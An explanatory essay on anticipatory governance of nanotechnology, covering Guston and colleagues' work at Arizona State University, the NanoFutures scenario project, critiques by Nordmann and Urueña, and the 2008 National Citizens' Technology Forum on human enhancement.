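# Anticipatory governance of nanotechnology: David H. Guston and colleagues on foresight, engagement and integration

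## What is anticipatory governance, and why did it begin with nanotechnology?

Anticipatory governance is an approach to new technologies that scholars of science policy in the United States developed in the 2000s. They argued that a society can build a capacity, spread among many people and institutions, to manage an emerging technology while there is still time, without having to predict its future. Daniel Barben, Erik Fisher, Cynthia Selin and David H. Guston set out the idea in 2008 in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, a chapter in the third edition of *The Handbook of Science and Technology Studies*. Guston, a political scientist, directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), the idea's test bed, from October 2005 to September 2016. Fisher had spent four years bringing the humanities into the engineering college of the University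 of Colorado. Selin studied how people contend over the future of nanotechnology, and Barben had written about "acceptance politics", which means calming a controversy so that a technology can go ahead.

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. At that size a material can have useful properties that its single atoms and visible pieces of it lack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2012). *Toward Anticipatory Governance* (Karinen and Guston, 2010) retells the usual history, which starts with a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined arranging atoms at will. Microscopes that could do this came in the 1980s, and in 1990 scientists at IBM spelled out the company's logo in xenon atoms. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal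 research programme, in 2000. Federal spending on the field rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, according to Fisher and Mahajan's *Contradictory intent?* (2006).

In 2000, when little nanotechnology actually existed, officials promised that it would bring a new industrial revolution. That same year, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating machines could drive humans extinct, and he urged scientists to give up some lines of research.

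### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described the difficulty that such a quarrel runs into. As Sarewitz (2011) restates it in *Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, many paths are open early in a technology's life, but people know too little about its effects to choose the best one. Later they know more, but by then industries and other technologies have grown up around it, powerful groups profit from it, and few options remain. For example, public concern about the car's internal combustion engine came long after the engine reached the market.

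The technology assessment movement of the late 1960s and 1970s tried to solve this problem by forecasting. Harvey Brooks, a founder of science policy as a field of study, wrote in 1976 that assessors should ideally forecast "the full spectrum of possible consequences" of an advance and leave the choice to politicians. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until it abolished the office in 1995. Sarewitz thinks the movement's original ambition was bound to disappoint because it required politicians to make unpopular decisions based on probabilities that nobody could verify. Brooks himself conceded that political momentum and bureaucratic power usually determined the decision.

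In the 1990s, the Human Genome Project paid social scientists and humanists to study its ethical, legal and social implications, and by law it spent five percent of its budget on this research. But these scholars worked apart from the geneticists, and nobody had set up a way for their findings to change the science or the policy.

### Real-time technology assessment

Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed studying a technology's social effects while the research was under way and feeding the results back to the researchers. They did not try to predict these effects, pointing out that building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can predict a hurricane far in advance. They argued that a society needs close monitoring, small reversible steps, and reflexivity, meaning the ability of people and institutions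 to notice the assumptions and values in their own work and to learn from them.

The wish for this kind of collaboration was old. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, traces it to Detlev Bronk, later president of the National Academy of Sciences, who in 1945 urged Congress to fund social science. Social scientists, Bronk testified, should work "hand-in-hand" with natural scientists, to deal with problems as they came up and to keep many others from coming up at all. (In 2002 Guston and Sarewitz had credited the same sentence to a National Research Council report that the economist John Steelman quoted in 1947.)

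Their programme has four components, which run at the same time and supply one another:

- Analogical case studies look to the past for patterns of public response. For artificial cells, the precedent might be organ transplants, or genetically modified organisms, where people reacted differently to medical and agricultural uses.
- Research program mapping uses publication databases and interviews to find out which laboratories are doing what, and where the gaps are.
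- Communication and early warning follows media coverage and uses surveys and other research to track what people know, want and fear, with attention to feelings as well as opinions.
- Technology assessment and choice brings researchers and lay people together to work through scenarios of the technology's effects, and then checks whether the meetings changed anything.

Guston and Sarewitz illustrate early warning with artificial zeolites, which are crystals of aluminium, silicon and oxygen with pores a few nanometres across or less. Chemists were learning to design the size and shape of these pores, and preliminary work suggested that the crystals might trap organic pollutants. Someone could then release them into dirty air to clean it. This would address public concern about pollution but raise a new concern, because people would breathe in the crystals and nobody would know how they behave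 in the environment. An early-warning team would ask people about this while the work was still in the laboratory, find out which concerns could become "showstoppers", and identify the groups with a stake in the outcome.

The findings would then go into the meetings. The assessors write an initial scenario, S. Researchers and lay participants discuss it and produce variants, S′ and S″. The researchers take these back to their colleagues and perhaps pose a different question or pick a different application. (A chemist might decide to fix the crystals inside a filter, for example, though Guston and Sarewitz leave the choice open.) Finally, the assessors document whether events came out closer to S′ or S″ than to S. This comparison can test the hypothesis that such deliberation leads scientists to make decisions that enhance desirable effects and reduce undesirable ones.

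In 2002 the method was only a hypothesis, and zeolites are a convenient case for it because anybody can see why breathing in crystals might be a problem. Guston and Sarewitz admitted that starting so early might make the exercise too abstract to attract non-experts. As one remedy, they suggested beginning with projects that raised issues similar to those in existing controversies, where groups with a motive to take part might already exist. For other projects, they thought organisers might have to advertise for participants or pay them. The method therefore looked more workable where past disputes gave some warning than for a technology without precedent.

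### The 2003 act and the centre in Arizona

The proposal got its chance with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed on December 3, 2003. In it, the U.S. Congress directed the federal programme to integrate research on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with nanotechnology research "insofar as possible". Congress also called for regular public discussions, through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences. In a consensus conference, a Danish format, lay people question experts and then write down their joint conclusions. Both provisions were still in the act as amended to December 2022.

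Scholars of science and technology did little to bring this about. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) found that these scholars had almost completely ignored nanotechnology until federal grants for studying it appeared around 2001. One exception was the political theorist Langdon Winner, who warned a House committee in April 2003 against repeating the isolation of the genome programme. The staff who drafted the bill had seen the same flaw, and one of them told Bennett and Sarewitz that integration was "common sense". The rest came from ordinary political bargaining. A Democratic representative supported the bill in return for its language on public participation, which Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed. Senate staff pushed for a national research centre because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of the committee's senior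 Democrat, had a good chance of winning it.

Congress may not have meant much by all this. Fisher and Mahajan compared the act's list of programme activities and found two conflicting policies. Activity 7 calls for "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology in the private sector, and the activities listed near it concern American leadership and competitiveness. Activity 10 requires that societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology", which takes time and might change the direction of research. The act does not specify who should consider these concerns, or with what authority. A House committee had also voted down an amendment to reserve five percent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. But the White House science adviser, John Marburger, described the societal provisions as "heavy machinery" and took them as a sign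 of unusual interest in Congress. Fisher and Mahajan concluded that the act could be either clever rhetoric to get nanotechnology past a wary public or the start of a new way of doing research, depending on how the agencies carried it out.

The later budgets fit the more cynical reading better. Karinen and Guston report that, of the $1.5 billion in the proposed 2009 budget, about $40.7 million was for education and societal research combined, hardly more than the year before. The Department of Defense, which by then funded over a quarter of the initiative's research, paid for no societal research under that heading.

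Still, the National Science Foundation acted on the law in August 2004, when it opened a competition for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society. In 2005 it split the award between Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, so the Arizona centre (CNS-ASU) received about half the money it had sought. Guston writes that the Arizona proposal cited the act and offered real-time technology assessment as the way to meet the act's requirements for public engagement and integration. The centre organised its methods into four programmes: analysis of research and innovation systems, public opinion and values, anticipation and deliberation, and reflexivity and integration. Historical analogy, the first component of the 2002 scheme, no longer had its own programme.

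Anticipatory governance began with nanotechnology partly because the technology was young enough to change, and at least as much because it had legislation and funding behind it. Bennett and Sarewitz thought nanotechnology already had a 15-year head start on serious thinking about how to govern it.

### What the term came to mean

The phrase "anticipatory governance" appears in the 2002 paper, where Guston and Sarewitz wrote that technological change is "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Eight years later, Karinen and Guston called this use "unselfconscious" and looked for the phrase's origin. They found sixteen works containing it, all but one from 2001 or later. Writers on public administration used it to mean foretelling the future and preparing for it, which seems to be its sense in the 2002 paper. Gupta, who had used it in a 2001 doctoral thesis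 on biotechnology, meant governing under scientific and moral uncertainty. Gupta, Guston and Sarewitz had all been at the same research centre at Columbia University in its founding years, and Karinen and Guston suspect that the phrase passed between them without anyone noticing.

So the authors' view of prediction stayed the same while the meaning of "anticipatory" changed. By January 2005 Bennett and Sarewitz were asking whether nanotechnology was "still amenable to anticipatory governance", and in 2007 Guston used the term in the title of a chapter about CNS-ASU.

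The writer Alvin Toffler had earlier proposed a related idea, "anticipatory democracy", in *Future Shock* (1970). Ordinary people would help oversee technological change, as a cure for the alienation that rapid change was causing. In 2010 Guston considered his own meaning "not radically different". He was more critical in a later essay for Zócalo Public Square, *The Muddled Legacy of Alvin Toffler*. He objected that Toffler had tied his town meetings to prediction, when the values citizens express at a meeting are of no use as data in a predictive model. Guston wanted citizens and experts to talk with each other instead.

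Sarewitz, citing the 2008 chapter, describes anticipatory governance as a process of improving society's capacity to guide technologies toward desired outcomes and away from undesired ones. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" that can draw on many kinds of input to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The last phrase reflects Collingridge's dilemma, in which technologies become harder to control as they become established.

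Guston derives "anticipation" from Latin words for "beforehand" and "to take into possession", and connects it with "capacity". Anticipating in this sense means getting ready for several plausible futures, rather than predicting one and pursuing it. A roadmap can fail to do this even when it includes scenarios. Karinen and Guston cite a 2006 white paper from the International Risk Governance Council, which laid out four generations of nanotechnology and then described different societies that might receive them. The technology's course was the same in every scenario, and Karinen and Guston could not see how any concern about risk would alter it.

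"Governance" is broader than government because it includes everyone whose decisions steer a technology, including companies, professional bodies, protesters and laboratory scientists. Karinen and Guston add that moving control from public officials to company executives would not be enough, since a few people at the top of any hierarchy know too little to plan for everyone. Governance also covers the options between what Guston calls "doing", which means letting the technology come and leaving people to adapt, and "banning", which means a moratorium. "Doing" follows the spirit of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, whose slogan ended "man adapts". The options between the two are licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, safety standards, codes of conduct, education and protest.

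To work in that middle ground, a society needs three capacities. Foresight means developing plausible futures of a technology so that people can deliberate about them, as CNS-ASU did with the written scenes of its NanoFutures project. Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public about a technology's goals and effects, whether at a monthly science café or in the national citizens' forum that the centre held in 2008. Integration means that social scientists and humanists work closely with natural scientists and engineers during research, often in the laboratory. Engagement and integration each correspond to a provision of the 2003 act, while foresight grew out of the scenario work in the 2002 programme. Barben and colleagues contend that none of the three can be built separately, and Guston counts combining them, which he calls "ensemble-ization", as another capacity.

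## How can people discuss a technology that does not yet exist?

The founders of anticipatory governance proposed to describe an imaginary product in detail, check with scientists that it could work, and then ask people what they thought of it. The aim, according to the 2008 chapter quoted in Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* (2011), was for people to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the issues that a new technology raises. According to Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Barben and colleagues were wary of technology roadmaps, which rely on forecasting to limit uncertainty, and saw more value in "vision assessment", the study of the assumptions behind futures that people are already promoting.

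Guston points out that the nanotechnology products already on sale showed hardly any sign of the revolutionary potential that justified most investment in the field. People who wanted to discuss that potential had to imagine it, and CNS-ASU set up its NanoFutures project for this purpose.

### The NanoFutures scenes

A team from several disciplines began by searching scientific papers, popular science and science fiction for claims about what nanotechnology would do. They used these claims to write ten short descriptions of future products, in a style that Selin compares to technical sales literature. The products all related to human enhancement and biology, one of the centre's themes at the time, and ranged from near-term ideas to distant ones.

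The team called these descriptions "scenes" because they cover only a product, whereas scenarios usually tell a whole story about a future society, with its politics and economy. It also called them "naïve" because it had deliberately left out the social consequences, so that readers would raise their own concerns. One scene described an implant that feeds information into the brain while its owner rests. In another, "Barless Prison", prisoners carry an injected drug that limits their movement, and a radio signal activates it if they cross a boundary. The others covered printed tissue for new organs, a monitor that detects disease from protein levels, artificial eyes with night vision, and a system that reads the DNA in sewage to screen whole populations.

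A prison like that is hard to call naïve. Selin concedes that choosing one scene over another already steers the conversation, and that presenting the future as a set of products may crowd out deeper questions about identity or religion. The team considered mixing positive and negative scenes, but Selin worried that pairing each "good" scene with a "bad" one would impose the researchers' judgment on everyone else.

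### Vetting by scientists

The team then took the scenes to scientists and engineers at Arizona State University. People tended to dismiss talk of nanotechnology's future as impossible, which ended the discussion before it reached any choices, so the team wanted to deal with technical objections first. In the workshops, they asked whether current knowledge allowed for the product, whether the scene captured what was interesting about the research, whether a better design existed, and what changes would make the scene more plausible. The scientists quickly answered that nobody was doing such work. The facilitator would then ask whether the device would work if researchers got past one technical hurdle, and the discussion continued.

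Many scenes needed only small changes. A senior scientist approved the sewage scene at once. The brain chip became a network of chips because scientists did not know enough about how and where the brain handles memory to rely on a single chip.

The scene that failed described an adjustable tattoo made with magnetic ink, which the wearer could rearrange using small electromagnets. An engineer used equations to show that such a magnet would pull the particles straight out of the skin instead of sliding them sideways into a new pattern. The engineer then worked hard to find an alternative and came up with a tattoo that a magnet could remove. Calculations supported this version, but none of the six scenes that passed vetting includes a tattoo. Selin does not explain why the other three scenes were dropped.

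The tattoo is the best evidence that vetting removed some errors. The objection was specific, anyone with the equations could check it, and it changed the result. But physical impossibilities are the easiest errors to check, because an engineer can calculate which way a magnet pulls ink. Nobody can calculate whether people will one day want chips in their heads, so passing the vetting did not make a scene likely.

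The team added two further checks. First, the scientists suggested search terms, such as "neuron chip", and researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran them against 4,700 publications to find the leading papers, authors, institutions and countries. The results showed whether anybody was working on the science a product would need. Second, workshop participants drew up a roadmap, working backwards from the finished product through the research it required, the obstacles and the likely dates. The chapter expresses doubts about roadmaps, but this one tested an imagined product without committing anyone to building it, and drawing it up sometimes led to a more elegant design. Selin calls the whole procedure "triangulation" because validation was impossible. Selin thinks it still compares well with the usual practice, in which a researcher makes an "utterly ungrounded prediction" of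 what more funding will do for society.

Getting scientists to take part was difficult. The team tried a mass mailing and delivered scenes by hand, then switched to focus groups but got only one session. They arranged the rest painstakingly, mostly with scientists who already knew the centre or had worked with science policy, and personal contacts "mattered a great deal". These scientists were probably more receptive than most, so their approval is weak evidence of what a sceptical chemist would have thought. Some of them did find the sessions useful. Ira Bennett, who ran many of the sessions, described a laboratory meeting at which eager students proposed ideas and the faculty kept them realistic. Members of the group told Bennett that the discussion had given the students a sense of where their daily work might lead.

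### The website

In May 2008 the centre opened a website with the scenes, a discussion forum and a wiki. Users could criticise a scene, add social detail to turn it into a full scenario, or write their own. The organisers told users that the scenes were fiction. They invited social scientists, university alumni, participants in the centre's national citizens' forum, nanotechnology enthusiasts, campaign groups and federally funded researchers. Selin acknowledges that the alumni and forum participants did not represent the public, and that the site excluded anyone without internet access. Science teachers, museum staff, defence analysts and an environmental group soon expressed interest in using the scenes in their own work.

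Selin describes this online stage as the main point of the project, but the 2011 article gives no participation figures or examples of what users wrote. It refers readers to a 2010 article for the analysis, *Envisioning nanotechnology*, in which Selin and Hudson asked how far the site had led to "genuine dialogue" and discussed the benefits and risks of such tools. The 2011 article is therefore better evidence that scientists can vet an imagined product than that strangers will deliberate about one online. In *Making Futures Public*, Rieder (2013) compared NanoFutures with two European projects and concluded that such research requires an unusually broad range of cultural and methodological resources, and that the promised shift from government to governance had not yet happened.

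### The scenario workshops

CNS-ASU also worked with individual research groups in three workshops, which Guston describes briefly. One involved a group preparing to enter a competition to turn sunlight into liquid fuel without using living organisms. In another, the centre's staff imagined futures for anticipatory governance itself. The third involved a laboratory developing a table-top device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appeared.

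Guston, the centre's director, reports that the workshop on the diagnostic device "led to changes in research focus" among the scientists. Anticipatory governance is meant to have this effect, and Selin could not report as much for NanoFutures. But Guston does not describe what the laboratory changed, or how he knows that it would not have made the change without the workshop. Laboratories adjust their plans for many reasons, such as a failed experiment or a new grant, so his report is promising but not conclusive.

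### Who decides what is plausible?

People need past cases to count or a tested model to call a future probable, and they usually have neither for a product that nobody has built. The NanoFutures team asked for plausible futures instead, and found that scholars had hardly studied the concept of plausibility. Selin writes that in practice it meant such things as "feasible, realistic, possible, tenable, credible or defensible". These are different standards, since a brain chip could be possible without being realistic.

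The centre therefore started a Plausibility Project, which held an international workshop in November 2009 and led to a collaboration with the University of Oxford. One early, tentative insight from the project, Guston reported, was that plausibility might complement or even replace probability when people assess several visions of the future at once.

In NanoFutures, scientists checked whether the scenes were technically plausible before anyone else discussed them. Selin considers this check secondary to the wider judgments about economic, social and political plausibility that the website was supposed to collect, but it still gave scientists a veto. Urueña argues that people judge plausibility by their own knowledge, values and interests, so different groups will disagree, and that anticipatory governance has no procedure for deciding whose judgment is legitimate. He suggests using the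 disagreement, because arguing about what is plausible can reveal assumptions that people did not know they held. This is harder when experts have already removed the scenes they disagree with.

### Polanyi, Soddy and the atomic bomb

In *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, Guston (2012) defends plausibility with a story about the atomic bomb. He is arguing against Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in 1962 that nobody can steer science because nobody can predict it. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," Polanyi concluded, "you cannot shape it." Polanyi recalled a BBC radio programme of January 1945 on which a listener had asked about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. He wrote that neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of any, and within months the first atomic bomb exploded.

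Guston's counterexample is Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had helped show that radioactive elements turn into other elements. He was using the term "atomic energy" by 1903. He lectured to the public about what it might do, although he had no idea how anyone could release it. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic energy and atomic warfare, and dedicated it to one of Soddy's books. Soddy recommended the novel to his students that autumn and warned them that research could serve evil as well as good. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. A year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and wanted to keep the idea secret because Wells had shown him what it would mean.

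Guston compares research to a jigsaw puzzle with orange and black pieces, which could turn out to be a pumpkin or a tiger. People need all the pieces in place to judge which picture is likely, but only enough of them face up to see which pictures are plausible. Guston thinks people should start asking what to do about a tiger once a tiger seems plausible. On this view, Polanyi was wrong to assume that people must predict science before they can influence what comes of it.

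Guston also disputes the anecdote. Polanyi had read Wells, knew Soddy, and had told Szilard that somebody ought to do the research on a chain reaction. The programme's transcript shows that Polanyi did answer the listener's question, with remarks on relativity and the medieval conception of the world. Guston concludes that Polanyi misreported the episode to protect the autonomy of science.

Soddy's case refutes the claim that nobody could have thought of the bomb in advance, but it cannot show how often such anticipation succeeds, because Guston picked it knowing the outcome. A fair count would also include Soddy's expectation that atomic power would bring about a utopia, and other scientists' warnings that did not come true. Guston calls the contrast between Soddy and Polanyi "almost a natural experiment", but if Polanyi already understood the connection between relativity and the bomb,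 as Guston's own evidence suggests, he is not an example of someone who failed to foresee it.

Foreseeing a danger is also different from governing it. Guston admits that Soddy convinced neither the wider public nor scientists like Polanyi, and that he all but excluded himself from the scientific community. Szilard had far more influence, but he used it in 1939 to get Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb, and the United States built one. Guston concludes that scientists cannot carry this responsibility alone and need social scientists to work alongside them. That may well be right, but the story doesn't show whether working with social scientists would have helped.

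### Can imagining the future blind people to the present?

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Nordmann thinks that trying too hard to imagine futures can make people worse at noticing what is in front of them. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they assumed the latest science would determine where energy came from.

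Nordmann does not object to preparing for accidents. Firefighters can train for an airliner hitting a nuclear power station because airliners and power stations already exist. He calls this the future in a "trivial" sense, meaning a later moment in the world we know. A society with mind-reading machines would, in his view, be a different world, and its people would have different values because they had grown used to the machines. Nordmann argues that we cannot know what such people would want, that it is paternalistic to judge their technology by our standards, and that trying to anticipate their world encourages the illusion that we control history. He would rather treat an imagined world as a proposal and ask whether we find it desirable, without assuming that it is coming.

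NanoFutures is open to some of this criticism. In a 2007 article that Urueña discusses, Nordmann objected to ethicists who begin with a remote "if" and end by treating it as an urgent problem. One of his examples was a link between brains and machines that threatens privacy, and the brain chip scene in NanoFutures is similar. But the organisers presented their scenes as fiction and invited criticism of them, which is close to what Nordmann recommends.

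Nordmann quotes Guston as arguing in 2013 that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future to concentrate on the present may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann answers that people can imagine a better world, and feel obliged to work towards it, without trying to foresee anything. He thinks the debate worth having is whether people who try to anticipate the future are exercising their freedom, as Guston believes, or submitting to whatever technology will bring.

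Selin accepts that talk about the future can draw attention away from the present, and that questions of toxicity, fairness and access often make more sense as questions about today. She defends such talk because technologies are easier to change early, and because people may find it more comfortable to talk at some distance from current fights over funding and definitions. Urueña reports that Selin also regretted Nordmann's lack of background in futures studies, where scholars have long distinguished between different uses of the future.

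Urueña gives the fullest reply. He separates four kinds of anticipation: predicting what will happen, planning towards a chosen future, exploring several alternatives, and examining the assumptions behind futures that people already promote. In his view, Nordmann attacks prediction, which anticipatory governance also rejects, and recommends practices that Urueña would call anticipation. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "anticipation" means, and Urueña partly wins it by using a broader definition. He concedes that planning and exploring can distract people from the present or give them an illusion of control, depending on how organisers run the exercise. He wants every exercise to include an examination of assumptions.

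Nordmann's fracking example is no better as evidence than the Soddy example, because both are single cases chosen after the fact. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), Urueña's review of 17 actual exercises from anticipatory governance and related approaches, is more useful. He found that the exercises strongly tended to explore a technology's possible impacts. Only five explicitly questioned its purposes, and some of those assumed that the technology should go ahead. The sample was small, and Urueña did not claim it was exhaustive. But it suggests that practitioners often don't ask whether anyone should want the technology at all, which is the question Nordmann most wants them to ask.

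### Is nanotechnology too vague to anticipate?

Critics have also doubted that nanotechnology, which spans materials science, biology, physics, chemistry and engineering, is definite enough to anticipate. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston responds to the complaint that his object is "relatively indistinct", and to the charge, similar to Nordmann's, that anticipatory governance shares the hubris of technoscience. He concludes that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution, but that it can help turn technology towards humane ends by letting previously excluded people offer their own visions of the future.

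NanoFutures offers a more practical answer. Selin notes that the distinctive features of nanotechnology are clearer in particular applications, and people can argue about DNA surveillance in sewers without agreeing on what counts as nanotechnology. Guston had also described the capacity he wanted as one for emerging technologies in general, of which nanotechnology was only one example. But an opinion about sewer surveillance is little help in deciding whether the government should fund nanotechnology as a whole, as Congress had done.

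## How were citizens and laboratory scientists brought into the process?

In their 2008 chapter, Barben and colleagues tied public engagement to foresight and integration. Guston later explained that engagement draws on foresight because people need several visions of the future before they can evaluate any. He thought that engagement at its best also leaves researchers and the public with a mutual understanding of values and goals. The Arizona centre's most ambitious attempt at engagement was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, which gave panels of lay people the NanoFutures scenes two months before the website opened.

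### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The forum adapted the Danish consensus conference, whose conclusions the Danish Board of Technology takes to parliament, the press and the public. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, note that Denmark is roughly twice the size of Massachusetts and has one central city. To make the format work across the United States, scholars at North Carolina State University had added online sessions so panels in different regions could talk to one another.

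The topic was human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology together with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to extend human abilities. Miller, in *Real World Nano*, points to a 2002 report on this combination that two scientific leaders at the National Science Foundation edited. Six universities hosted panels, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. They advertised in newspapers and online, screened applicants for conflicts of interest, and chose 74 people. (The forum's brochure, which the Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* quotes, gives 86; perhaps some dropped out.)

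Each panel met for a weekend to discuss a 61-page background document and decide which issues mattered. Over the following weeks, all six panels joined nine two-hour online sessions, in which they typed questions to one another and to five experts, including a philosopher and specialists in brain implants and medical regulation. The panels then met for a second weekend and each wrote its own report, and nobody tried to reach a national consensus.

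The six panels' reports still overlapped a good deal. All the panels doubted that existing regulation was adequate, and some proposed a new agency while others preferred to strengthen the Food and Drug Administration. All wanted more public information and more panels like their own. Five of the six put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people, and five wanted fair access. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions. Only three raised military uses, environmental damage, or the right to refuse an enhancement.

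The panellists also filled in questionnaires before and after, and some of their answers moved a long way.

| Panellists' views | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks | 82% | 66% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Government should guarantee access if the average American cannot afford it | 57% | 63% |
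| Insurers should pay for most enhancements | 74% | 55% |
| Average support for government research spending, from 1 to 11 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| No opinion on how risks compare with benefits | 55% | 3% |

After deliberating, the panellists opposed four of the five enhancements in the questionnaire, all except an implant to catch diseases early. The four included bionic eyes, which they had supported at the start, and drugs that stop prisoners escaping, which they had opposed all along.

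Whether the panels turned against enhancement in general is less clear. At first, more than half of the panelists had no opinion on whether benefits would exceed risks. The share who expected them to do so later doubled from 23 to 46 percent, while the share who expected the reverse rose from 6 to 28 percent. Among those with an opinion, about half were optimists both before and after, but the share of pessimists rose from roughly one in eight to more than one in four.

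The sample is small, so the fall from 82 to 66 percent amounts to about a dozen people. Hamlett and colleagues also compare the panellists' answers only with their own earlier ones, so they cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading 61 pages about brain chips.

The panels were also less representative than the organisers hoped. Hamlett and colleagues call them "somewhat more liberal and educated" than the population, which understates the difference. Only 14 percent were conservative, against 36 percent nationally, and 31 percent had been to graduate school, against 9 percent. The applicants leaned the same way, so the problem began with who volunteered. The brochure described participants as having "no previous expertise or experience in nanotechnology", but according to the Foresight Institute's *National Citizen's Technology Forum held on nanotechnology*, one of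 the people selected, Stuart Scott, was a senior associate of the institute, which is devoted largely to nanotechnology.

### Typing, time and influence

The American forum added online sessions to the Danish model, but most panellists came to prefer meeting in person. The share who preferred this rose from 33 to 70 percent, while the share who preferred to deliberate online fell from 18 to 3 percent. Guston has accepted that concerns about the quality of the online sessions are "reasonable". But the forum needed them to connect what would otherwise have been six local meetings on the same subject.

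He also accepted concerns about the demands on panellists. They gave up two full weekends and 18 hours online, plus reading time, and received $500 when they finished, or about $10 an hour if each weekend day lasted eight hours. Someone with a weekend job or small children would have found it difficult to take part, and a format open only to people with free time will tend to draw an unrepresentative group.

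No one had to listen to the citizens. Like earlier American forums of this kind, this one was a university research project with no place in official policymaking. The 2003 act had called for citizens' panels but set no rule for what agencies must do with the conclusions. Hamlett and colleagues could only urge decision-makers to "pay careful attention".

The panellists seem to have understood this. They finished the month feeling more competent to discuss such issues but less confident that their opinions or actions could affect political outcomes. The report's executive summary mentions only "increased feelings of efficacy", but the decline in confidence appears several pages later.

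Other observers shared the panellists' doubts. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, described Congress as almost entirely unfamiliar with this kind of citizen assessment, although American groups had tried European methods at least 16 times. David Rejeski, who had helped check the forum's background document for balance, wrote in the preface that public engagement had "high rhetorical value" among people in science and technology but "little practical impact on decision-making". At a workshop summarised in Davies (2011), *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance*, Jason Gallo of the Science and Technology Policy Institute said that public opinion had so far had little effect on federal nanotechnology policy, but he expected that to change, perhaps after an accident.

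### Is it worth asking people who know almost nothing?

*Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* addresses the more basic objection that the public cannot usefully advise on a subject it has barely heard of. Guston appears to grant the premise, describing the public as "almost utterly naïve toward nanotechnology", but he answers that new venues for discussion can amplify the "still, small voices" of previously excluded people.

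That explains why people should be heard, but a sceptic will ask whether they have anything useful to contribute. North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* mentions a stronger worry, that group deliberation might make opinions worse. For example, people may adopt a group's view to avoid standing out.

The forum's results are fairly encouraging. The average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3. On a stricter scale from −6 to 12, which rewarded certainty as well as correctness, it rose from 3.7 to 9. In a confidential-style check on conformity, about 90 percent of participants agreed that their group's report reflected their own preferences, and only 3 percent objected to many of its main points.

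Much of what the panels discussed did not require technical knowledge. A person can judge whether insurers should pay for a brain chip, or whether the state should drug prisoners, without knowing how to make the chip or the drug. Sclove argues that lay people are often especially good at judging such questions, because experts tend to leave their own value judgments unstated.

The objection has more force against opinion polls. At the 2011 workshop, Dietram Scheufele, who studied public opinion for the centre, explained that people judge an unfamiliar technology through filters such as religion, party and trust in scientific authority. A poll on nanotechnology may therefore mostly reflect those filters. A month of study can correct for this, but it also makes the 74 participants less like the public they represent. Their conclusions are evidence of what Americans might think if they had time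 to study the subject, and a politician may reasonably care more about what voters think now.

The centre also had cheaper ways to reach people. Its science café met one Friday a month during the academic year at the Arizona Science Center in Phoenix and drew 40 to 50 people on average. Each session paired a natural scientist or engineer with a social scientist or humanist, so the audience heard experts from different fields talk to each other before joining in. The centre also worked with a federally funded network of science museums that sent nanotechnology demonstration kits to more than 300 museums. The centre contributed a background paper on social issues for museum staff and posters answering visitors' common questions. The museum work reached by far the most people, but it was mainly education, and the posters gave visitors no way to tell scientists what they thought.

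### Midstream modulation

In the 2008 chapter, integration brings social scientists into the laboratory. According to Guston, the chapter argues that public values from engagement should inform this work. The arrangement can easily become a token one. Berube (2018) observes that scientists sometimes add a social scientist to a large grant as "window dressing", and that this person is usually the only one from their field on the team.

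Erik Fisher, one of the chapter's authors, wrote *Midstream Modulation of Technology* with Mahajan and Mitcham. The paper divides a technology's development into three stages. Upstream, governments and funders decide what research to authorise. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out. Downstream, companies and users decide whether to adopt the results, and regulators step in. Fisher and his co-authors accept that the stages overlap and feed back into one another.

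Most attempts to govern technology run into Collingridge's dilemma because they come either early in its development, when little is known about it, or late, when little can be changed. In between, researchers make many small choices about materials, methods and goals. Fisher and his co-authors thought these choices could be adjusted, or "modulated". They took the term from the Dutch scholar Arie Rip, who doubted that anyone could forcefully redirect a technology but thought people could nudge processes already under way.

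They describe modulation as developing in steps. At first, researchers do it without noticing, as when a chemist throws leftover material in the ordinary bin because everybody in the laboratory does. It becomes reflexive when the chemist sees that this is a choice and that it affects people outside the building. It becomes goal-directed when the laboratory changes its practice for a reason, such as keeping the material out of the water supply.

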